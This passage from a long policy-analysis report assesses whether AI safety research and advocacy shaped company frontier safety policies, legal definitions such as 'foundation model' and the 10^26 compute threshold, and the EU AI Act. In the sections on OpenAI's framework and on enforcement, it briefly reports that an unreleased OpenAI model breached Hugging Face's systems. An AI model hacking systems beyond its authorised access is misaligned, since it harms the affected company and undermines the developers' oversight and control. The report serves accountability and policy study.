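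| Claimed contribution | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals shaped Anthropic's 2023 policy | Documented and substantiated | Anthropic credited an unpublished framework and explained how the group had helped |
| ARC Evals shaped OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies | Plausible | The idea came first, but both companies could have followed Anthropic |
| The British summit prompted Anthropic to publish | Plausible | The timing fits, and Anthropic's explanation is ambiguous |
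| Anthropic's example influenced its competitors | Plausible | They followed within months, but the claim is Anthropic's |
| The Seoul commitments led later companies to publish | Plausible | The count rose around the deadline, but eight signatories did not comply in full |
| Companies hoped to forestall regulation | Unsupported | The motive makes sense, but no public document shows it |

### What the companies changed

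A policy's first publication is one outcome, and each later revision is another. Most revisions have been mixed:

| Date | Developer | Added or strengthened | Loosened or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | A threshold for models that speed up AI research | Up to six months between full assessments instead of three; no fixed safety margin in tests |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | A threshold for models that help state weapons programmes | The promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
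| April 2025 | OpenAI | More detail on when safeguards are sufficient | Persuasion as a tracked risk; stricter limits on release |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | – | Protection of model weights against sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Regular public reports on risk, and a roadmap of safety goals | The promise to keep its own risks acceptable whatever competitors did |
| April to July 2026 | Anthropic | Outside trustees' power to request external review; a duty to disclose redactions | Access to unredacted risk reports for all staff with regular clearance |

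Anthropic was unusually candid about 2024 in its log of policy revisions. It admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the required safety margin. The new policy relaxed both rules. Anthropic argued that the short interval between evaluations had led to rushed tests, and that nobody could yet predict the margin reliably. Both reasons are sensible, but when a company changes a rule after breaking it, outsiders have little confidence that it will follow the next one.

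The May 2025 change had similarly awkward timing, because Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first put that level of protection into force. The log lists the change as a minor revision, and Anthropic explained that stolen weights were not the main danger at that level of capability.

#### Anthropic withdraws its unilateral promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. A harvester could describe what happened next as a negative outcome:

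On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its frontier safety policy and withdrew its commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. The change is significant because Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, and others could cite its retreat to justify their own. The new policy also requires public risk reports, which the old one did not. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with ARC Evals on the original idea, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, pressed for the change for about a year and led the rewriting. Competing developers also contributed, since Anthropic gave their expected behaviour as its reason for the change.

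Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, repeats that reason. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its leading competitors can make such a case and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it has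 not committed to doing so.

The evidence for Karnofsky's role comes mainly from his own account. He expected the change to upset people, so he had less reason to exaggerate his part in it than someone claiming a success. A harvester should still ask colleagues who opposed the change whether his role was decisive.

METR's 2023 proposal may also have contributed to the retreat. It suggested letting a developer continue despite inadequate safeguards if its competitors posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic avoided that admission by changing its policy before such a crisis. METR had supplied part of the reasoning, but Anthropic adopted a less demanding version.

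An evaluation of METR that credited it with Anthropic's 2023 promise but ignored the promise's withdrawal would be too favourable. It would be unfair, though, to blame METR for everything a former collaborator did after joining another organisation.

#### OpenAI loosens its framework, then finds it insufficient

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that could block a release, saying that it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead restrict political campaigning through its terms of service and monitor how people used its models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reason unconvincing because the old framework's highest level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. In September 2025 Google DeepMind, by contrast, added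 harmful manipulation to the risks its own framework covered.

According to Fortune, OpenAI also became willing to release a "high risk" model with suitable precautions, and would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released something similar. It had previously ruled out releasing any model rated above "medium". Some of this difference comes from a change in what the ratings measure. In 2023 OpenAI rated the risk that remained after its safeguards, whereas the 2025 levels describe what a model can do before safeguards are applied. The allowance for competitors did loosen the policy, and it resembles the reasoning Anthropic adopted ten months later.

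OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for minimising them. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not specify how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

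In August 2026 OpenAI decided to rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives two reasons: an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another model, Astra, appeared close to the "critical" threshold for hacking ability. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the new framework was still being prepared. A harvester could record the decision to revise, but not yet whether the revision would make the rules stricter.

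The harvester would have to record one reported setback as disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied that the team still existed. Reassigning the team's members would be a different outcome from ending their work, so the harvester would have to establish who now did each task.

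### If the harvest had closed in 2024

A harvest looks only at a chosen period, and the choice can decide whether this case looks like a success:

| | Closed in December 2024 | Closed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Had promised to keep its own risks acceptable; had relaxed some testing rules | Had withdrawn that promise and begun publishing risk reports |
| OpenAI | Had ruled out releasing models above medium risk | Had loosened its limits, paused some training and begun a new framework |
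| Other companies | Google DeepMind had a policy, and many others had promised one | Twelve companies had published; eight signatories had no qualifying policy |
| Rules | Europe was drafting its code, and California had no such law | The European code and the California law were in place |

The 2024 harvest would have been accurate about what had happened by then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the edition then in force, still contained the unilateral commitment, and a substantiator would have confirmed it. A funder might reasonably have paid METR to promote similar policies, but would have been wrong to assume that the commitment would last.

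The later harvest would look better in a simple count because it would contain more adopters and two new sets of official rules, but it would also contain the loss of the strongest promise in the first policy. The harvester should link the withdrawal to the original outcome so that readers see both. For promises that a company can revise on its own, the description should also include the date someone last checked that the promise was still in force.

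### Do the policies bind anyone?

People have argued about these policies from the start. In October 2023, *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023) indexed the debate on the forum LessWrong. One post it listed called the policies "pauses done right", and another called them "risk management done wrong".

Defenders of frontier safety policies can now point to the law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the companies' policies as a foundation for these rules and for New York's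 RAISE Act. That influence is plausible because the legal duties closely resemble what companies were already doing, but an account by the people who drafted the laws would be better evidence.

Under the California duty, a company must follow its own framework but can choose its own thresholds, so a developer could comply by following an undemanding policy. In 2023 METR expected that outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had set for themselves, but this part of the law doesn't set any standards for thresholds.

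Anthropic also addresses the law's requirements in separate compliance documents. It withdrew a promise from its voluntary policy, but that does not by itself show that its legal obligations became weaker. A harvester would have to compare both sets of documents.

The best test of whether a policy restrains a company is how the company acts when compliance is burdensome. OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 offers some evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models intended for release. The company had also put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

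OpenAI's framework was only one possible cause of the longer pause. The company had stopped some work immediately after the Hugging Face breach, and the breach alone might have been enough to cause it. The framework is more likely to have contributed to a smaller change. After determining on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. The 2025 framework requires safeguards for critical models even during development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach that level and would need stronger safeguards.

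Internal records could show whether staff had proposed the same monitoring before they applied the threshold. If they had, the framework may have added little. But if managers had refused to pay for the monitoring until the threshold required it, that would be strong evidence that the framework made a difference.

Anthropic's experience supports both sides. Karnofsky believes the old policy got many departments to cooperate on preventing users from extracting weapons advice, and that the company would not have done this so well without it. He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed the next thresholds, because crossing them would have required a pause. He did not think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable judgements. But a rule can distort the tests that are supposed to trigger it, so a harvester would want to check whether drafts of risk assessments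 became more reassuring as a release approached.

Critics would have a strong case if companies usually loosened a threshold after private tests showed that a model was about to cross it. Outsiders can see when a policy changed, but they seldom know when the company first saw the test results. Comparing companies with and without policies when their models reached similar abilities would also help, though careful companies may be more likely both to write a policy and to install safeguards. In California, the first case against a developer for breaking its own framework would show whether a court can hold a company to it.

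## Research terms enter laws and official documents

California's law on frontier developers applies to "frontier models", which it defines as "foundation models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. Researchers had published both terms and the threshold by the summer of 2023. Anyone who coined one of the terms or argued for the threshold can now cite the law as evidence of influence.

"Policymakers adopted our term" is still too vague for a harvester to check, because it could describe a minister's speech or a regulator's fine. A term can reach four levels of uptake:

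1. An official text mentions it.
2. An official text defines it.
3. The definition triggers a duty, so that someone must act because a model falls under it.
4. An authority enforces the duty, for example by demanding documents or imposing a fine.

The levels measure legal force, not a researcher's influence. A term can reach the fourth level for reasons unrelated to the people who coined it, and research can change a policy that uses none of its terms.

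### How to trace a term

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest dated use | Which texts came too late to be the source | That the first user influenced later ones |
| Distinctive wording | That two texts are related | Which one came from the other, or whether both copied a third |
| Citations | That the drafters knew of a work | That it changed their decision |
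| Successive drafts | When wording arrived or disappeared | Who proposed it, unless the amendments carry names |
| Drafters' testimony | Who proposed the wording, and why | The truth, if the drafter has forgotten or wants the credit |

Dates work as a hoop test, meaning that a claim of influence fails if the document came before the term. The European Commission published its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, and Stanford researchers introduced the term "foundation model" that August, so the term cannot have influenced the first draft.

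Shared wording is harder to interpret. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as a kind of "machine-based system". The EU's AI Act took its definition from the OECD, as *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) points out. The US Congress had used nearly the same words as the OECD in a 2020 statute, which President Biden's executive order on AI cited. Someone who compared only the order and the AI Act might wrongly think that the EU had copied the US.

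People also keep using the same terms when they change jobs. Jade Leung co-wrote an influential 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI while at OpenAI, and later became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute. If a phrase from the paper appears in one of the institute's documents, the institute's staff may have found the paper persuasive, or Leung may have reused the phrase. Ideas can also move from government into research, when former officials publish what their colleagues already thought.

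#### Counting citations

Laws rarely cite research, so counts of policy citations rely on related reports and consultation papers. The usual source is Overton, a database launched in 2019 that covers think tanks and campaign groups as well as governments. A "policy citation" may therefore only mean that one think tank has cited another's work. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) similarly describes the counts as a measure of attention from policymakers "or at least from authors of policy documents".

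*How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy* (2022) matched 2,071,085 publications cited in Overton, a database of policy documents, to Scopus, a large index of academic work. These made up just under 5 per cent of the Scopus items that had a DOI, the standard identifier for publications. An AI paper with one policy citation would therefore have more policy citations than most research, though the citation might come from a charity's briefing.

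A web search in December 2026 found no study that counted policy citations of AI research specifically. In *Overton*, Szomszor and Adie (2022) judged the Overton database good enough for citation analysis in some fields, and named health, economics, social care and the environment. Because Adie works for Overton, the absence of AI from that list is more informative than the favourable judgement of the fields on it. A citation count would also miss the cases below, in which drafters used researchers' terms without citing them.

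### "Foundation model" loses its place in Europe

In August 2021 more than a hundred Stanford researchers published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They wanted a name for models such as GPT-3, which a developer trains once on a huge range of material and others then adapt to many tasks. Several official texts contain the name, parts of the definition, or both:

| Date | Text | Term | Wording |
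|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021, later revised | Stanford report | Foundation model | "trained on broad data at scale"; "generally using self-supervision at scale" |
| June 2023 | European Parliament's draft of the AI Act | Foundation model | "trained on broad data at scale"; "designed for generality of output" |
| October 2023 | US executive order | Dual-use foundation model | "trained on broad data; generally uses self-supervision" |
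| 2024 | Final AI Act | General-purpose AI model | "using self-supervision at scale" |
| September 2025 | California's Senate Bill 53 | Foundation model | "Trained on a broad data set"; "Designed for generality of output" |

(In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting parts of its own training material, such as the next word, without labels from people.)

The Parliament and the White House both used a name that Stanford had coined and began their definitions with Stanford's words. That combination is very hard to explain without the Stanford report, even if the drafters found the words in someone else's summary of it. But Stanford supplied only the general description. The White House added "dual-use", a minimum size of tens of billions of parameters, and a high level of performance at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Stanford's definition also did not include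 the duty to report to the government.

The EU did not adopt the term because an older one, "general-purpose AI", was already in use. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) lists several definitions of "general-purpose AI" proposed in 2022, and EU governments used the phrase in their December 2022 position. The governments and the Parliament then agreed on "general-purpose AI model" when they negotiated the final text. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes the final definition as covering a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks".

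The final definition still covers foundation models, although it does not use the term. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024) interprets it as including both foundation models and generative AI. A harvester who searched only for "foundation model" might therefore record a failure by mistake. The phrase "using self-supervision at scale" also matches Stanford's report, although the Parliament's definition had not included it. The negotiators may have taken the phrase from the report, or from elsewhere, since it is a common technical phrase. Their working drafts would show when they added it.

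California's Senate Bill 53 repeats the phrases "generality of output" and "wide range of distinctive tasks" from the European Parliament's abandoned definition. The final AI Act uses "distinct" rather than the slightly odd "distinctive", so the Californian drafters, or somebody whose text they used, had probably read the Parliament's draft.

Rishi Bommasani, the first author of Stanford's 2021 report, was also a lead writer of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in 2025. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) credits the California report with first outlining the approach of Senate Bill 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and the state checks their claims. But Scott Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped to write *Trust but Verify*, had also worked on the California report, so a harvester would want the legislature's staff to confirm that the approach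 came from it.

### "Frontier AI" changes its meaning

"Frontier" was a loose word for the most advanced models until July 2023, when two groups gave it different definitions. On 6 July, researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies published *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper Leung helped to write. It defined frontier models as "highly capable foundation models that could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to threaten public safety.

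On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. They applied the term "frontier model" to large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". This definition is based on how a model's capabilities compare with those of existing models and does not include danger as a criterion.

The British government's definition is closer to the companies'. In the spring of 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, and by September it had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In October, before the summit at Bletchley Park, it defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The companies that made safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024 used almost the same definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India*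 (2026) lists definitions based on how dangerous a model is, how advanced it is, and how much computing power it involves, along with the view that "frontier AI" is hype.

This supports a common objection to tracing terms, that people can adopt a word without its original meaning. For example, a hypothetical model released in 2023 could help an amateur make a pathogen. By 2026, dozens of models are more capable. The old model is still as dangerous, so it still meets the researchers' definition, but it no longer meets the British one because it no longer matches the most advanced models. A regulator who used the British definition would overlook it.

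*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) blurred the terms further by treating "frontier AI models" and "dual-use foundation models" as two names for advanced general-purpose AI, although the American definition, unlike the British one, required dangerous abilities. California then gave "frontier model" a third meaning, based only on the amount of computation used in training.

The British government may have kept some of the researchers' meaning outside the definition. Its October paper was largely about dangerous capabilities, so readers would have understood why the government cared about frontier models. Still, a researcher who claimed the British definition as a success would need to say which idea the government had adopted.

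The paper and the Forum are also not separate sources, because employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped write the paper, and OpenAI and Google then helped found the Forum. British officials were talking to the same companies before the summit. To find out where the government's wording came from, a harvester would have to see the drafts or ask the official who wrote them.

### How 10^26 reached the White House

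Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Lawmakers find it convenient because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test.

*Frontier AI Regulation* offered 10^26 operations as an example of a possible threshold in July 2023. On 19 September, Jeff Alstott of the research organisation RAND suggested the same figure to a Senate subcommittee. Alstott (2023) described it in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* as "several times larger than any AI system made before". He proposed requiring developers above the threshold to protect their models from theft. Six weeks later, Biden's executive order required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until officials wrote a more detailed technical definition.

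A hostile witness has described RAND's part in this. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate's commerce committee, wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to demand an explanation. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz relayed three accounts from a *Politico* article:

- Matheny had acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped to draft it.
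- A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions.
- *Politico* reported that a senior information scientist and other RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section that contains the reporting duty.

Alstott had given the Senate the same job title, so he was probably the scientist. Cruz was attacking the order as the work of unaccountable insiders, so he wanted RAND's role to look large, while RAND had a reason to play it down by the time the spokesperson commented. Both sides still agree that RAND contributed to the text.

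Cruz exaggerated in writing that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott had proposed independent assessments before release and said the government could hold back a model that failed. The order required companies to report the results of their own safety tests but gave the government no power to block a release.

The 10^26 figure is weaker evidence of RAND's influence than it looks, because it was an obvious choice for drafters who wanted a round number above the training compute of every existing model. If there was a 50% chance that they would have picked it without reading the research, then even if reading it made the choice certain, the match would only double the odds that the research had influenced them. Alstott had also worked at the White House before joining RAND, so he may have discussed the threshold with officials in either job.

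The European Union chose a threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A developer can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

### What happened when Trump revoked the order

The American reporting duty rested on an executive order by President Biden. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, without specifying which part. Covington judged in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the most relevant provision was one that lets a president collect information for studies of the defence industry. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the duty lost its basis.

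The number remained in other texts. A US export rule issued a week earlier also used 10^26 to identify what *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes as "controlled models". The government abandoned that rule in May 2025, but California adopted the same figure in September. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws as well.

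Because a harvest that closed in 2024 would have missed the loss of the federal duty, the following table separates the highest level that each item reached from its position in December 2026:

| Item | Where | Highest level | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | European Parliament's draft | Defined | Replaced |
| Dual-use foundation model | US executive order | Triggered a duty | Revoked |
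| General-purpose AI model | EU law | Enforced | In force |
| Frontier AI | British government papers | Defined | Still without a legal duty |
| Frontier model | California law | Triggers a duty | In force |
| 10^26 operations | US executive order | Triggered a duty | Revoked |
| 10^26 operations | California law | Triggers a duty | In force |
| 10^25 operations | EU law | Enforced | In force |

The Parliament's draft is at the second level even though it attached duties to foundation models, because nobody ever had to obey them.

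Europe reached the last two levels a year apart. Duties on general-purpose AI began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and fine developers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

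The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, so the office is already enforcing the duties that apply above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, though a request for documents is the mildest of its powers. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

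California's definitions did not help with that incident either. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Senate Bill 53 did not cover the breach and that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, considered this a mistake.

### Verdicts on the three items

| Claimed contribution | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Stanford report gave the US order and the Parliament's draft their term | Documented | Both use the coined name with closely matching definitions |
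| The Stanford report shaped the final AI Act's definition | Plausible | One phrase matches, but it is common technical language |
| *Frontier AI Regulation* led Britain to adopt "frontier AI" | Plausible | The paper came first, but the British definition is closer to the industry forum's |
| RAND helped to draft the US reporting duty | Documented | RAND acknowledged helping with the order, and *Politico* reported written drafts |
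| RAND or earlier researchers supplied the figure 10^26 | Plausible | They proposed it first, but it was an obvious number to choose |
| Research on compute thresholds led to Europe's 10^25 | Plausible | The idea came first, but the figure is different |

Neither documented contribution is substantiated. The only evidence for the first is matching wording, and the second relies on a *Politico* report rather than a public statement by an independent official who worked on the order.

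### Does computing power still track capability?

A harvester who records a compute threshold as an outcome would have to explain why the threshold matters. The usual reason is that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, calls training compute a useful proxy for capability, but warns that a fixed threshold will cover a growing number of models as companies spend more. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models to have passed 10^25 floating-point operations by the end of 2028.

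By December 2026, some very capable models also fell below a fixed threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives figures on how Anthropic's models had improved. According to the summary in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set performance records. The threshold was several times higher than any model had reached in 2023, but by 2026 far more capable models could stay below it.

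The main reason is that developers have found more efficient ways to train. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many tests on one scale to compare models without assuming how capability depends on compute. They estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that needed 10^26 operations in late 2023 would need roughly 5 × 10^23 in late 2026, about 200 times fewer. An earlier forecast by CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected that the cost of reaching a given capability would fall 1,000-fold in five years. That is a slower rate, about fourfold a year, even though it includes cheaper hardware.

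The claim about "most" Claude models allows for exceptions, however. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic had clarified that its figure includes the training done after the first, most general stage. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could still have used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, the American threshold still applies to the company's strongest models. A model trained with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations is also well above Europe's threshold.

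*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports Kaplan's view that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26. It also reports that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the American threshold to 10^25. The lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the rules, so the figures are hard to dismiss as an excuse to avoid regulation.

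Developers can also make a model more capable without training a bigger one. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a frontier model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model that is already trained, and using more computation each time the model answers a question. With enough computation at the answering stage, an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24. Neither Europe's threshold nor Biden's counted computation used to answer questions.

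Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, but also many that pose little danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommended in 2024 that regulators use compute only to decide which models to examine further, update the threshold as technology changes, and add other measures. Europe's rules come closer to this, since the Commission can designate a powerful model that used little compute. California's definition has no such exception, but the law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027.

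## Civil society groups claim influence on the EU AI Act

Most of the EU's AI Act regulates what people use AI for. It bans a few uses and attaches duties to others that it classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applicants or assessing asylum claims. Human rights groups lobbied on these rules for years. Many had grants from the European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from private foundations and has published what its grantees say they achieved. A harvester can therefore start from these claims.

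### What the grantees reported

The European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023) draws on written reports from sixteen groups that began their funded work in 2021. They include the digital rights organisations Access Now and EDRi, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), and groups that represent patients, sex workers and undocumented migrants. The groups reported in April 2023, two months before the European Parliament voted on its position on the Act. The Fund published its summary in October and added the result of the vote.

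One advantage of this order is that the groups could not adjust their accounts to fit the result. But the reports could not explain the vote, and the Fund's summary includes no interviews with the people who voted.

The Fund lists twelve positions that its grantees had advocated and the Parliament adopted. It names the groups behind eight of them and credits ICCL alone with four. One of ICCL's four is the inclusion of general-purpose models, which EU governments had covered in their position six months before the vote. The boldest claim is one of attribution. EDRi, which helped to coordinate the coalition, said that "without this coalition there wouldn't be any of the achievements".

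The grantees and the Fund both had reasons to judge the grantees' influence generously. The grantees were writing to a body that might fund them again, and the Fund used their results to argue that more money would achieve more. The Fund, then called the European AI Fund, had already credited the same grantees with "tangible impact in changing legislation" in a summary of their mid-term reports. The 2023 summary does record some failures. The groups did not get an outright ban on the use of harmful AI against migrants, and they found it hard to influence the Council, where national governments negotiate, because it was closed and opaque.

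One of the smallest claims would be among the easiest to test. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for the Act, and ICCL pointed out errors in the request. The Fund says that the Commission corrected the errors and that no other organisation had raised them. A harvester could compare drafts of the request to see whether the errors disappeared after ICCL wrote. If they did, the main rival explanation would be that a Commission official had noticed them independently.

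### Three provisions from demand to law

In November 2021 more than a hundred groups, including several of the Fund's grantees, published joint demands for the Act. Comparing what the groups wanted with three versions of the law shows where the text moved toward them and where it moved back:

| Provision | Groups' demand | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
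| Remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd | Ban in public places | Ban on live use by police, with exceptions | Ban on all live use and most later use of recordings | Ban on live use by police, with exceptions |
| Emotion recognition | Ban | Mostly a duty to tell people about it | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
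| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Duty on all users of high-risk systems | None | Duty on nearly all such users | Duty on public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers |

The Parliament's text was only an opening position, so a harvest that stopped in 2023 would have overstated what the groups won. On biometric identification, the final Act is much closer to the Commission's first draft than to the Parliament's version. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2023* counts partial bans on remote biometric recognition and social scoring among its grantees' victories, but the Commission had proposed partial bans on both in April 2021, when the grantees had barely begun their funded work. The grantees may still have helped to stop governments from weakening the bans, but that would be a different outcome and would need its own evidence.

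The groups won about half of what they wanted on emotion recognition. According to the Fund, technology companies had said that the tools help autistic people, so Access Now and EDRi consulted organisations of autistic and disabled people, who doubted that such tools were needed or would work. The coalition then used their views in its position. This account shows how the groups prepared their case, but a harvester would still need a legislator to confirm that the case had influenced the outcome.

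### One claim as an outcome description

The rights assessment makes the best test, because the Commission had proposed nothing like it. The Fund's claim is that the Parliament adopted a position its grantees had advocated. A harvester might rewrite it like this:

> *Outcome.* On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position on the AI Act that would require nearly all organisations to assess a high-risk AI system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. *Significance.* The Commission's proposal contained no such duty. The final Act kept the duty for a smaller group of users. *Contribution.* In November 2021 a coalition that Access Now and EDRi helped to coordinate asked for this duty. Its members briefed legislators and organised hearings. The European AI & Society Fund paid for some of their staff. *Others who contributed.* Members of the Parliament negotiated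 the text. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency had recommended such assessments in 2020.

The claim that the groups contributed is plausible. It passes the hoop tests, since the groups made their demand well before the vote and had access to the people who voted. But the match between their demand and the text is weak evidence, because Parliament could have taken the idea from the Fundamental Rights Agency without ever hearing from the groups.

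A harvester could look for stronger evidence in the Parliament's records, which name each amendment's sponsors. If an amendment repeated distinctive wording that the coalition had circulated, the harvester could ask its sponsors where the wording came from.

The closest the Fund's summary comes to an independent witness is Brando Benifei, one of the two legislators who led the Parliament's work. The Fund says, without quoting him, that he recognised at public events that campaigns by Access Now and EDRi helped to bring facial recognition into the negotiations. From this it concludes that the campaigns resulted in the Parliament's vote for a biometric ban. But Benifei could sincerely credit the campaigns with raising the subject and still believe that the Parliament would have voted for the ban anyway. He also wanted strict rules, so he is closer to a campaign partner than to a neutral official.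 A legislator who voted against the ban and blamed the campaigns for it would be a better witness.

### Governments and industry

The Fund's summary leaves out nearly everyone who could have contradicted it, an example of omitted-informant bias. The most important omission is national governments, because the final text changed in their negotiations with the Parliament. The Fund knew that governments mattered and gave the Centre for Democracy and Technology an extra grant to reach them. This led to a roundtable hosted by the Spanish government while it chaired the Council, which the Fund calls "well-received". The officials who attended could say whether any government changed its instructions afterwards.

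Industry is the other absent party. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, studied how companies influence AI policy, mainly in the United States. They held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024 with people from government, research and civil society. Three interviews were with people at European Union think tanks and one with someone at a British one. Four kinds of influence came up most often:

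| Kind of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings and hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture: influencing researchers who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management: choosing what policymakers get to know | 9 |

These numbers count the interviews that mentioned a kind of influence, and are weak evidence of how much it achieved. Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a list of mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. They also didn't contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The Fund asked campaigners about their own success, while Wei and colleagues asked outsiders about the companies' success, so neither source includes an account from a company lobbyist. Most of Wei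 and colleagues' interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured American policy, meaning bent it to serve private interests over the public's.

One European interviewee told Wei and colleagues that 77 per cent of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. This is good evidence that companies had access, but it does not show what they gained from it. Interviewees also described attempts to weaken the Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its compute thresholds, but neither change concerns the three provisions above.

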